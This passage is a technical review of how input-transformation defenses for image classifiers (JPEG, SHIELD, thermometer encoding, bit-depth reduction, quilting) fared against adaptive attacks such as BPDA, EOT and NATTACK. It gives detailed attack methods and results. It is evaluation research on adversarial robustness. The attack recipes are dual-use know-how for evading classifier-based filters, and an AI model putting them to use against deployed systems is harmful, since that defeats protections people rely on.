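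Shin and Song used the surrogate, a cubic version of JPEG, in both passes to make adversarial images, then tested them on TensorFlow's real encoder. An attack built for quality 50 left the classifier with 0.6% accuracy at that quality. The cubic version is never off by more than an eighth of a rounding step, so the network received nearly the same image as it would from real JPEG. The same images left 45.9% accuracy at quality 25, so the surrogate has to match the quality setting. To cover several settings, Shin and Song added up gradients from versions at quality 25, 50 and 75 and one without compression, giving larger weights to the versions where the loss was still low.

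Sitawarin and colleagues also used cubic rounding in both passes and note that this differs from BPDA. But they studied only differentiable transformations, and they appear to have built the smooth rounding into the defense itself. If so, the defense had no true rounding step for the attack to approximate badly, and their results do not conflict with those of Athalye and colleagues.

The evidence suggests that running the real g forward matters more when the surrogate's output is less like g's. An attacker who has g on their own computer loses nothing by doing so. Liu and colleagues could not do this, because each step of the attack would have required an upload to Facebook.

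### Why a wrong gradient can point uphill

Athalye and colleagues justify BPDA empirically, without a theorem. They found that slightly inaccurate gradients, averaged over many steps, still lead to adversarial examples. For rounding, though, we can work out when the method should succeed.

Because the true gradient of rounding is zero, the attacker needs a direction in which a step of ordinary size raises the loss on average. Averaged over one full rounding interval, rounding has a slope of exactly 1, so using the identity function in place of rounding when computing gradients gives the exact derivative of averaged rounding. If the network's score is linear, the resulting direction is the best available in expectation.

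For a nonlinear network, the surrogate's estimate of the change in loss has an error. When a pixel crosses a threshold, its rounded value jumps by s and the loss changes by L(z + s) − L(z), while the surrogate's estimate is s · L′(z). The difference is about ½ · s² · L″(z), so it grows with the square of the jump and with the curvature of the loss. Reducing the bit depth from 7 to 3 makes the jump 18 times larger and this error about 330 times larger.

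The approximation error can reverse the direction of the attacker's step. Suppose the loss is |z − 85|, where z is the rounded pixel value, and the pixel is at 90, which rounds to 72.9. The slope there is −1, so BPDA lowers the pixel to 82 to increase the loss. But 82 also rounds to 72.9, so the loss stays at 12.1. Raising the pixel to 92 would have changed z to 109.3 and increased the loss to 24.3. An attacker can avoid some of these failures by restarting from other random points.

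The sign of the surrogate's slope also matters. Rounding never decreases as its input rises, so a surrogate with a positive slope agrees with it about the direction of any change. The same holds for JPEG on a grayscale image, leaving aside clamping. Write C for the matrix of the discrete cosine transform and dᵢ for the surrogate's slope at coefficient i. The estimate is then CᵀDCv, and its product with the network's own gradient v is

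vᵀCᵀDCv = Σ dᵢ · (Cv)ᵢ²

If no dᵢ is negative, this sum isn't negative either, so before the attack reduces the estimate to signs, it never points against the network's gradient. The identity and the cubic satisfy this condition, but the Fourier series does not.

### When BPDA fails

A surrogate needs a useful derivative, and having outputs similar to g's doesn't guarantee one. For example, g matches its own outputs exactly, but its derivative is zero. The function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope oscillates between −9 and 11.

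This may explain a failure that Sitawarin and colleagues found in the evaluation of BaRT, a 2019 defense by Raff and colleagues that applies a random series of image transformations. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and backpropagated through the imitations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense because the original code was not available. They then attacked it with several kinds of gradient, using EOT, 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the defense's accuracy under each attack.

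| Gradient for the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations, identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity throughout | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact | not available | 26.1% |

Pretending that the transformations did nothing worked better than imitating them. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons:

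- Each output pixel of an imitation depends only on input pixels within about 11 positions, but cropping and enlarging a 224-by-224 image moves pixels much farther.
- Training may have stopped at a poor solution.
- The imitations learned from untouched images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered.
- The attack multiplies the derivatives of ten transformations in a row, so one bad factor can spoil the whole product.

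Every imitation had a mean squared error below 0.01. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, this still allows a typical error of up to about 25 gray levels, more than the attacker's perturbation budget.

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that BPDA is unreliable and that defenses of this kind should use only differentiable transformations, so that evaluators can compute exact gradients. The results support a narrower criticism, that the evaluation went wrong mainly because it used trained imitations of transformations that have usable derivatives. The identity attack is also BPDA by Athalye and colleagues' definition, and the strongest attack on the full defense used BPDA wherever no exact gradient was available.

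BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN. One likely reason is that Defense-GAN replaces each image with a generated one, which discards any part of the attacker's change that the generator can't reproduce, while the gradient from the identity surrogate still includes those directions.

Athalye and colleagues describe another approach for defenses of this type, called reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as x = G(u), choosing G so that the transformation leaves every such image unchanged. Then f(g(G(u))) = f(G(u)), and the attacker can search over u using only the derivatives of f and G. This attack failed against Defense-GAN because the defense's search was imperfect. For bit-depth reduction, no smooth G exists because the rounded images are isolated points with no continuous path between them.

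## Why did thermometer encoding look robust, and what happened when it was attacked?

Thermometer encoding looked robust because its designers tested it with too weak an attack, then trained the network against that same attack. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, their best network appeared to classify 79.16% of adversarial images correctly. An attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

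### Why a discrete code seemed promising

Buckman and colleagues presented thermometer encoding at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written a 2014 paper that attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks. The encoding was meant to break that linearity by giving the network a separate weight for each brightness threshold.

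The weak point in this reasoning is that the network can still be close to linear in the zeros and ones of the code. In a code with 16 levels, the thresholds lie about 16 gray levels apart, so an attacker who may change each value by 8 gray levels can push about half of the values across a threshold in whichever direction they like. In a CIFAR-10 image, that flips roughly 1,500 entries of the code. Goodfellow's argument that many small coordinated changes add up then applies to the entries, much as it did to the pixels.

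The number and spacing of the thresholds therefore matter. Their effect is still under study in weightless neural networks, which look up stored bit patterns instead of multiplying inputs by weights and often take thermometer codes as input. According to *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026), a code with few, evenly spaced levels is relatively stable because a small perturbation often crosses no threshold. Placing the thresholds according to the distribution of the data can make the network more sensitive, because some thresholds end up close together.

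Buckman and colleagues tested their encoding on handwritten digits, house numbers and two sets of small photographs. They reported better accuracy on adversarial examples from all four datasets, with no loss on ordinary images. Accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 93.20% to 94.30% on the digits and from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, one of the photograph sets.

Plain quantization, which rounds each pixel value but leaves it as a single number, brought no comparable gain. In the original tables, the accuracies with and without it differed by only 0.31 points (42.09% against 41.78%). This fits the designers' theory, since a rounded number still enters the network through a single weight. It fits equally well with another explanation, that the thermometer code needed a new kind of attack and the new attack was weak.

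### Logit-space projected gradient ascent

Buckman and colleagues knew that PGD could not work on their network, because the code has no useful derivative. They therefore designed an attack for the encoding, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over codes instead of pixel values.

For each pixel value, the attack lists the codes that the attacker can reach within the budget. It gives each of these codes b an adjustable score u_b, called a logit, and turns the scores into shares with a softmax:

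p_b = exp(u_b / T) / Σ_c exp(u_c / T)

The shares are positive and add up to 1, and the network receives the average of the allowed codes, weighted by these shares. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attack can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and adjust them to raise the loss. The temperature T changes at each step. At the end, the attack picks one code for each pixel value.

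Suppose the code has 16 levels and a pixel is at gray level 100. With a budget of 8, the attacker can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. The only threshold in that range is at 95.6, so the pixel's code can have either five ones or six. If the scores are 0 for five ones and 1 for six, the network receives the following value as the sixth entry.

| Temperature | Sixth entry | Change in the entry per unit of score |
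|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

At a low temperature the network receives almost exactly a real code, but the scores barely affect that input, so hardly any gradient gets through. At higher temperatures the gradient is larger, but the network receives values such as 0.73 or 0.52, which no real image produces. Its gradient at such a point may have little to do with how its output changes when the entry switches from 1 to 0.

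LS-PGA was probably weak mainly because it uses its approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against thermometer encoding than BPDA.

### The warnings in the original tables

Buckman and colleagues tested their networks with LS-PGA and used a 7-step version of it to generate examples for adversarial training. They also tried a black-box attack, where they made adversarial examples on an ordinary adversarially trained network and tested the encoded network on them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

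| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer code, no adversarial training | LS-PGA | 50.5% |
| Thermometer code, adversarial training | LS-PGA | 79.16% |
| Thermometer code, adversarial training | Transferred examples | 67.96% |
| Version with 64 levels | LS-PGA | 69.37% |
| Version with 64 levels | Transferred examples | 51.82% |
| Ordinary inputs, adversarial training | PGD, as already published | 50.00% |

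The transferred examples did more damage than LS-PGA, even though they were made without access to the network under attack. An attacker with full access could have used the same images, so LS-PGA was missing adversarial examples that were easy to find. These results show only that the best network's robust accuracy was at most 67.96%. For the 64-level version the upper bound was 51.82%, which left almost none of its advantage over ordinary adversarial training.

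*Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which Goodfellow also co-wrote, had already described this pattern in 2017 in networks that had learned to mask their gradients.

Accuracy also collapsed once the attack's budget slightly exceeded the one used in training. A network that had really become less sensitive to small changes would probably lose accuracy more gradually.

The headline comparison was also flawed because its two numbers came from different attacks. The 50.00% came from PGD on a network with a sound gradient, and it matches the result Mądry and colleagues had reported for 7 steps. The 79.16% came from LS-PGA on a network where PGD could not run. Both numbers are upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the first is fairly tight and the second turned out to be very loose, so the gap between them reflected the difference in attacks at least as much as the difference in networks.

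### BPDA against the encoding

Athalye and colleagues released their attack in February 2018, before the conference took place. The encoded network without adversarial training had kept about 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. BPDA reduced this to 1% at ε = 0.015, half the original budget, and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Athalye's group found that the encoding gave no measurable improvement over a standard network.

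The adversarially trained version was more robust. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original claim, measuring about 80% accuracy under LS-PGA at ε = 0.031. BPDA then lowered accuracy to 30%. For adversarial training on ordinary inputs, they report 47% in their results table and 50% in their graph of accuracy against perturbation size. Adding the encoding therefore lowered robust accuracy by 17 to 20 points.

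The 30% figure still overstated the networks' robustness. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, attacked the same trained networks without using their gradients. The attack keeps a probability distribution over perturbations. At each step it draws a batch of samples (300 in the standard setting), fits each one into the perturbation budget, runs the perturbed images through the classifier, and moves the center of the distribution toward the samples that hurt the classifier most. The loss for a single image is a step function of its pixels, but the average loss over a spread of images changes smoothly, for the same reason that averaging over a window turned rounding into a slope.

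Li and colleagues report the share of correctly classified images that each attack fooled. Accuracy under each attack at ε = 0.031 is the share not fooled multiplied by the network's accuracy on unaltered images (88.5% with the encoding and 87.3% without it).

| Attack | Adversarial training, ordinary inputs | Adversarial training, thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO (black-box) | 72.5% | 88.5% |
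| QL (black-box) | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| BPDA (white-box) | 46.4% | 21.2% |
| NATTACK (black-box) | 45.5% | 7.8% |

For ordinary inputs, the last three attacks agree to within 7 points, and the two strongest are less than a point apart. For the thermometer code, every stronger attack lowers accuracy a great deal, so there is little reason to think that 7.8% is the lowest it can go. Li and colleagues' own run of BPDA also lowered accuracy below the 30% that Athalye and colleagues had published.

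ZOO fooled the encoded network on none of the images, with or without adversarial training, although BPDA and NATTACK both fooled the version without it on every image. ZOO needs no access to the network's internals, but it estimates derivatives from small changes to the input, which rarely cross a threshold. It almost certainly ran into the same flat steps that stop PGD. A black-box attack that estimates the same derivative from outside therefore can't be relied on to expose a shattered gradient.

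QL does better because it samples the loss at random points around the current image. Li and colleagues used it to find out what made their own attack stronger. QL fooled 42.3% of the images on the adversarially trained thermometer network. Enforcing the budget inside the function being averaged, rather than after each step, raised this to 54.7%. A change of variables that keeps pixel values in their valid range raised it to 83.3%, and standardizing the losses within each batch raised it to 90.9%. These changes to the attack alone cut the network's apparent robustness by more than half.

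Li and colleagues also found that few adversarial examples made for other networks fooled this one. The transferred examples in the original tables had shown that LS-PGA was failing, but they greatly understated how badly.

### Why adversarial training against a weak attack goes wrong

Adversarial training is supposed to lower the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. In practice it lowers the loss at whatever perturbation the training attack returns. Write A(x, θ) for the image that the attack produces from x when the network has parameters θ. Then

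L(θ, A(x, θ), y) ≤ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the examples its attack finds, with the aim of also lowering the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations. If the attack is strong, the two losses are close, and lowering the first also lowers the second. If the attack is weak, the worst-case loss can be much higher, and training does nothing directly to close the gap.

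Because θ appears inside A, training can also lower the left side by changing the network so that the attack finds weaker perturbations. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* measured this effect on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and a colleague had trained against a single-step attack for an earlier study. The perturbations from a single-step and a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

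The gradient was larger on average in the trained network, at 0.17 against 0.10, so it had not vanished, but it pointed in unhelpful directions.

Adversarial training had also weakened the perturbations themselves. Single-step examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 caused a separate, undefended network, Inception v4, to misclassify 39.2% of images, while examples made on the adversarially trained version caused it to misclassify only 31.1%. If the trained network had only learned to withstand strong perturbations, examples made on it should have remained strong against other networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* compares this to reward hacking, where a system achieves its formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

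Athalye and colleagues give a simpler explanation of the thermometer result, which is that the network had trained against the comparatively weak LS-PGA and could not adapt to a stronger attack. The published numbers don't show how much of the damage came from training on easy examples and how much from the network learning to mislead LS-PGA. Either way, the encoding had weakened the attack that adversarial training depends on. Mądry and colleagues could train on ordinary inputs with PGD, which finds perturbations close to the worst, but Buckman and colleagues had to train on thermometer codes with LS-PGA, which failed to find adversarial examples for half of the images that had them, even before adversarial training began.

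Training on LS-PGA examples made the encoded network somewhat more robust. Under BPDA, its accuracy was 0% without this training and 30% with it. Training a network without the encoding on ordinary PGD examples would have improved robustness much more.

The same failure still occurs in forms of adversarial training that use less computation and have no input transformation. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against the fast gradient sign method at ε = 8/255. In one pass through the training data, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still resisted the one-step attack used for training, so nothing in the training process showed a problem.

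Pan then repeated the training and saved the network's weights at short intervals. Within 100 batches of training images, the cosine similarity between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD attack dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy on unaltered images meanwhile rose from 73% to 80%, so training would have seemed to be going well to someone watching only that number. Pan also moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the weights after the collapse. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss is nearly the same at both ends, minimizing it does almost nothing to move the weights back.

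A slightly better attack, three steps of PGD at 2 gray levels each, did not reveal the collapse either. Accuracy under it rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was defeating the network. To detect the collapse, Pan runs the 10-step attack on separate validation images after every epoch. If accuracy has dropped too far, Pan undoes the collapse by resetting the weights to their running average. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented the collapse in all of Pan's runs. Buckman and colleagues' main test could not have detected a similar failure, because it used LS-PGA, the attack they had trained against.

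## What did JPEG, bit-depth, total variation and quilting defenses achieve against an informed attacker?

They achieved very little. Between 2016 and 2018 researchers reported that these transformations restored much of the accuracy lost to adversarial examples, but they had mostly made those examples for a network without the transformation. Once attackers took the transformation into account, accuracy fell to 0% or close to it for total variation minimization, image quilting and ordinary JPEG compression. Against bit-depth reduction, attackers found a misclassified image near every picture they tried. Very strong JPEG compression has kept more accuracy in some tests, though the true accuracy under attack is probably lower than those tests measured.

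### JPEG compression

Dziugaite and colleagues did not claim that JPEG was a sufficient defense. Their ImageNet classifier, OverFeat, labeled 58% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives its accuracy on images altered by the fast gradient sign method, before and after JPEG compression at quality 75.

| Budget in gray levels | Accuracy without compression | Accuracy with compression |
|---|---|---|
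| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression recovered 25 of the 35 accuracy points lost at a perturbation budget of 1, but only 8 of the 49 lost at a budget of 10. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that JPEG was far from a solution, even though the attacker in their test did not know the images would be compressed.

In December 2017 Shin and Song tested an informed attacker. They used their differentiable JPEG, combining gradients over several quality settings, to make an ImageNet network output one particular wrong label out of 1,000, which is harder than causing any wrong label. The table gives the share of 1,000 images on which they succeeded with perturbations of at most 7 gray levels.

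| Attack | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Takes JPEG into account | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Shin and Song's reported success rate of up to 691 times the baseline's comes from the last column. It compares 691 successful images with one, so a second success for the baseline would have halved the ratio. The success rates are more informative than the ratio, which is only about 9 at quality 75 even though the informed attack does better there.

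A budget of 3 gray levels was enough for attacks that aimed only to cause a wrong label. At JPEG quality 75, accuracy fell to 9.5% under the attack that ignored JPEG and to 1.1% under the informed attack. At quality 25, accuracy was 60.2% on unaltered images, 44.2% under the attack that ignored JPEG, and 10.6% under the informed attack.

### Why a perturbation made for the bare network is fragile

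An attack on the bare network f has to change only the output of f, so it has no reason to find a perturbation that survives compression. A linear score shows how little it can take to undo the result. Suppose the correct label leads the nearest wrong one by s, and the attack lowers this lead by (1 + m)s, which puts the wrong label ahead by ms. If a fraction r of the attack's effect gets through the transformation, the lead becomes

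s − r(1 + m)s

and the image stays misclassified only if r is greater than 1/(1 + m). With m = 0.02, a transformation that removes just over 2% of the effect restores the correct label. With m = 1, it has to remove half.

DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which early defenders often used, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so in their usual settings they stop with m close to zero. Researchers regarded them as strong because their perturbations were so hard to see, but such small perturbations were also easy to destroy.

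Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, reducing images to 4 bits raised accuracy from 0% to 84% against the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack, but only from 15% to 21% against the much cruder fast gradient sign method. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of about 0.3, compared with 0.86 for the fast gradient sign perturbations. Testing only against the Carlini-Wagner attack would have made the defense look far more robust than it was.

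The perturbation also depends on the details of the system the attacker targeted. Shin and Song ran an iterative attack with a budget of 1 gray level against the bare network and against the network behind JPEG at quality 25, then tested each set of images on both.

| Attack made for | Accuracy of the bare network | Accuracy behind JPEG at quality 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| Bare network | 1.6% | 52.0% |
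| Network behind JPEG | 62.2% | 12.9% |

The second and third rows mostly measure how poorly a small perturbation transfers from one system to a slightly different one. If the second row were evidence that JPEG removes adversarial perturbations, the third row would equally be evidence that *removing* JPEG is an excellent defense. The early tests of input transformations also measured this poor transfer.

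### SHIELD

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) is a more elaborate JPEG defense. It cuts an image into 8×8 blocks and compresses each block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of those qualities, then vote on the label. The defense was attractive partly for its speed, as it could compress 50,000 images in about 150 seconds.

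The abstract reports that the approach eliminates up to 98% of gray-box attacks and 94% of black-box attacks. The gray-box attacker had the original network's parameters but didn't know about the defense. The black-box attacker had the original network but not the retrained ones.

The percentages are shares of lost accuracy that a defense recovered. DeepFool lowered the undefended network's accuracy from 75.59% to 9.78%, a loss of 65.81 points. Plain JPEG at quality 100, the lightest compression available, brought accuracy back to 74.41%, recovering 98% of the loss. SHIELD reached 71.88%, recovering 94%. The lightest compression did best, which suggests that DeepFool's perturbations were very fragile, so this result is weak evidence of how much protection JPEG gives. Against the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 4 gray levels, accuracy was only 44.00% with quality 100 and 59.29%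 with SHIELD.

Das and colleagues described both Shin and Song's attack and BPDA but tested neither. They wrote that it was unclear whether Shin and Song's attack would work against SHIELD's additional randomness.

Shin and Song's approach also worked against SHIELD, with modifications. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) tested the defense against attackers who knew more about it. Five of the six researchers had also written the original SHIELD paper, so this was largely the defenders checking their own work. Their attack used Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG and replaced the majority vote, which has no useful gradient, with the average of the four networks' scores. To handle the random block qualities, they compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities and averaged over those as well, so they didn't have to imitate the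 block-by-block randomness.

The attack was 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 16 gray levels, run on 1,000 ImageNet images. The target was always the label the system had considered least likely. The table shows how the original ensemble did as the attacker learned more.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy | Images given the attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | not applicable |
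| The network architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| The architecture, the defense and its settings, but no parameters | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

An attacker with full knowledge left 17 of the 1,000 images correctly classified, got the label it wanted on 643, and caused some other wrong label on the remaining 340. An attacker without the parameters had to train four similar networks and attack those. This attacker could not control the label, but still caused errors on nearly four in five images. Having the real parameters of one of the four networks left accuracy almost unchanged, at 20.3%.

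Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained one. They trained four new networks from scratch, which lowered the average cosine similarity between any two networks' parameters from 0.64 to 0.42. The new ensemble was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 77%. Under the fully informed attack, it gave the attacker's chosen label on 48.9% of images, down from 64.3%, but its accuracy was still only 2.2%. Training from scratch therefore hinders an attacker who needs a specific label, such as someone trying to pass as a particular person, but does almost nothing against one who needs only a wrong label, which may be enough to slip past a filter.

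The appraisal also found a mistake in the original evaluation. SHIELD's code cropped each image to its center, a common training step that evaluators normally turn off, and the attacks had not accounted for it. Cornelius noticed the problem when adversarial images failed against the public code but fooled another implementation with the same compression and parameters. With the crop disabled, the images fooled the public code too. Further experiments showed that cropping had contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness, so some of the apparent effect of JPEG came from the crop. The 2019 tests did not use the crop.

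### Bit-depth reduction and feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full access to the trained network but did not know that the operator was reducing the images' bit depth. Against this attacker, reducing images to 4 bits raised average accuracy over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 2.3% to 44.8%. On ImageNet, the average over nine attacks rose from 2.8% to 52.1%.

Feature Squeezing's main proposal was a detector that rejects an image if squeezing it (reducing its bit depth or smoothing it) changes the network's prediction too much. The detection score is the largest ℓ1 distance between the network's probabilities for the original and for any squeezed version, and ranges from 0 to 2. The paper set the threshold to reject at most about 5% of ordinary images. The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and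 ImageNet.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 98% and 100% of the Carlini-Wagner examples that fooled the network, but only 55% of those from an iterative sign attack and 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method. The attackers did not know about the detector.

He and colleagues had already attacked an early version of feature squeezing in 2017. To attack bit-depth reduction alone, they ran an optimizer on the network without the rounding, and after every step they checked whether the network misclassified a rounded version of the image. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits and on handwritten digits at 1 bit.

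| Defense | Average ℓ2 distance, handwritten digits | Average ℓ2 distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit-depth reduction (1 bit for digits, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing (3×3 for digits, 2×2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector combining bit depth and 2×2 median smoothing | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Reducing the bit depth made the attacker's perturbations larger, by a factor of 2.8 on the digits and 4.4 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the distance of 0.945 is still a root-mean-square change of only about 4 gray levels. On the digits, the distance of 3.86 corresponds to about 35 gray levels, which is easy to see, although the digit remains readable.

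To attack the combined detector, He and colleagues added the gradient from the median-smoothed copy to the gradient from the original. They left out the reduced-depth copy, whose gradient is zero, but included it when they computed the detection score. They kept only misclassified images with a low score. On the digits, the average score was 0.209, below the detection threshold of 0.3076. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for unaltered images.

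On CIFAR-10, the attack on the combined detector needed a distance of 0.601, while the attack on bit-depth reduction alone needed 0.945. This is surprising because the detector should be at least as hard to beat, since an image that passes it with a low score must normally get the same wrong label after rounding. The attack on rounding was probably far from optimal, perhaps because it had only the bare network's gradient. If so, the factor of 4.4 overstates the protection that rounding gave on CIFAR-10.

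In a later version of the detector, presented in February 2018, Xu and colleagues argued that it considerably complicated an adaptive attacker's task, but wrote that its robustness to such attackers needed further investigation. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, then attacked this version using the same networks and thresholds. They ran existing attacks on the bare network, without modeling the squeezing, and raised a confidence setting, κ, which is the margin by which the wrong label's score must exceed all others. κ is the quantity ms in the linear example above.

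On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack caused undetected misclassifications on 32% of 100 images at κ = 10, the setting Xu and colleagues had used. The rate rose to 78% at κ = 30, 96% at κ = 50 and 100% at κ = 70, while the average ℓ2 distance of the perturbations grew from 0.274 to 2.827. On handwritten digits, its success rate rose from 0% at κ = 10 to 87% at κ = 40, and a variant that also keeps the sum of the absolute changes small reached 97%.

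This attack is stronger but not adaptive, because it uses no information about the squeezers. It shows that much of the detector's success depended on the attacker stopping too early. Knowing the defense probably still helps. He et al. needed an average distance of 0.601 to beat their version of the detector on every CIFAR-10 image, while Sharma and Chen needed 1.416 to beat theirs on 96%. This comparison is rough because the two detectors used different squeezers.

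### Total variation minimization and image quilting

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* made the strongest claims for transformations that are both random and hard to differentiate. According to its abstract, the best defense eliminated 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Guo and colleagues' gray-box attacker has the network's architecture and parameters but does not know about the defense.

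"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" claims that a complex, non-differentiable and possibly random transformation would make an attack difficult even for someone who knew both the network and the transformation. Its experiments did not test an attacker with that knowledge. At one point the paper describes some of its gray-box results as "white-box", which may have added to the confusion about what was tested.

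The black-box test was particularly favorable to the defenses. Guo and colleagues made adversarial images for an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested transformed versions of them on other networks trained on transformed images. The attack therefore didn't account for either the transformation or the network being tested. The best combination of defenses kept about 71% accuracy, compared with 75% on unaltered images.

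The attack in the harder gray-box test targeted the retrained networks directly but still left out the transformation. Perturbation size is measured by normalized ℓ2 dissimilarity, which is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at an average dissimilarity of 0.06.

| Defense | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Iterative fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 |
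|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation minimization | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Image quilting | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Random cropping and rescaling | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.2% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 22.2% |

The last row is a network trained on adversarial examples made for several other networks. Guo and colleagues describe their defenses as 18 to 24 times more robust than this network against DeepFool. But the attacks on this network used the gradient of the whole system, while the attacks on the other three defenses left out the transformation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gave their defenses an advantage. They also note a disadvantage, since adversarial training assumes some knowledge of the attacks and their defenses do not. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which they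 had also tested, were already weak in the gray-box setting.

Athalye and colleagues carried out the informed attack a few months later. They first reproduced the original finding on a different network, Inception v3, where the strongest defenses kept over 60% accuracy at a dissimilarity of 0.01. They then combined BPDA and EOT, which lowered the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% and made the network assign a randomly chosen target label to 100% of the images. According to Carlini's (2018) talk slides, they had shown their results to the defenses' designers and published the code.

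The attack paper gives the perturbation budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the summary table. The 0.05 is almost certainly a slip for 0.005. The text equates the budget with a normalized dissimilarity of 0.01, which is the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square pixel value. A change of 0.05 would therefore require a typical pixel value of 5, on a scale where pure white is 1, while a change of 0.005 gives 0.5, which is ordinary for a photograph. The corrected budget is a typical change of about 1.3 gray levels, about a sixth of the perturbation in the gray-box table above.

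Athalye and colleagues mention one possible exception, based on correspondence with the defense's designers: quilting may be stronger when the attacker does not know the exact quilting process. Neither group tested this. A secret patch database resembles a cryptographic key in that the defender can replace it by sampling a million new patches. But Guo and colleagues drew their patches from the public ImageNet training set, so an attacker could build similar databases and average over them. The SHIELD appraisal suggests that this kind of secrecy might give only partial protection, since an attacker without the parameters lost control over the label but still cut accuracy by two-thirds.

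### Later tests under one attack

*Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a redesigned JPEG, tested several of these defenses. When the attacker was unaware of the defense, quilting averaged 50.5% accuracy and total variation minimization 59.8% across six attacks on ImageNet images. When the attacker knew the defense and ran 100 iterations of BPDA, on a different network, accuracy fell to 0% for quilting, total variation minimization, bit-depth reduction and JPEG at quality 75.

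Stronger JPEG compression raised accuracy under attack from 34% at quality 20 to 45% at quality 10, but accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 78% to 68% and 61%, respectively. The redesigned JPEG quantizes most of the wave patterns coarsely but spares the few that matter most to the network. At its strongest setting, it had 60% accuracy under BPDA and 74% on unaltered images.

These figures are upper bounds from a single attack that treats compression as the identity function, an approximation that gets worse as the quantization steps grow. Shin and Song approximated the rounding more closely and made the network output their chosen label on 69.1% of images at quality 25. The networks and perturbation budgets differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a better attack would probably reduce the accuracy left at qualities 10 and 20.

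The table below compares each defense's original test results with its results against an informed attacker. The two results in each row often come from different networks, images or perturbation budgets, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

| Defense | Attacker in the original test | Original result | Result against an attacker who knew the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | Knew the network, not the compression; budget 1/255 | 48% accuracy, against 23% without JPEG | 18.0% accuracy at 1/255, 1.1% at 3/255 |
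| SHIELD | Had the original network, not the defense | Recovered up to 94% of lost accuracy | 1.7% accuracy and 64.3% targeted success at 16/255 |
| Bit-depth reduction, CIFAR-10 | Knew the network, not the rounding | 44.8% accuracy at 4 bits, averaged over eleven attacks | Misclassified example found for every image at 3 bits, average ℓ2 distance 0.945 |
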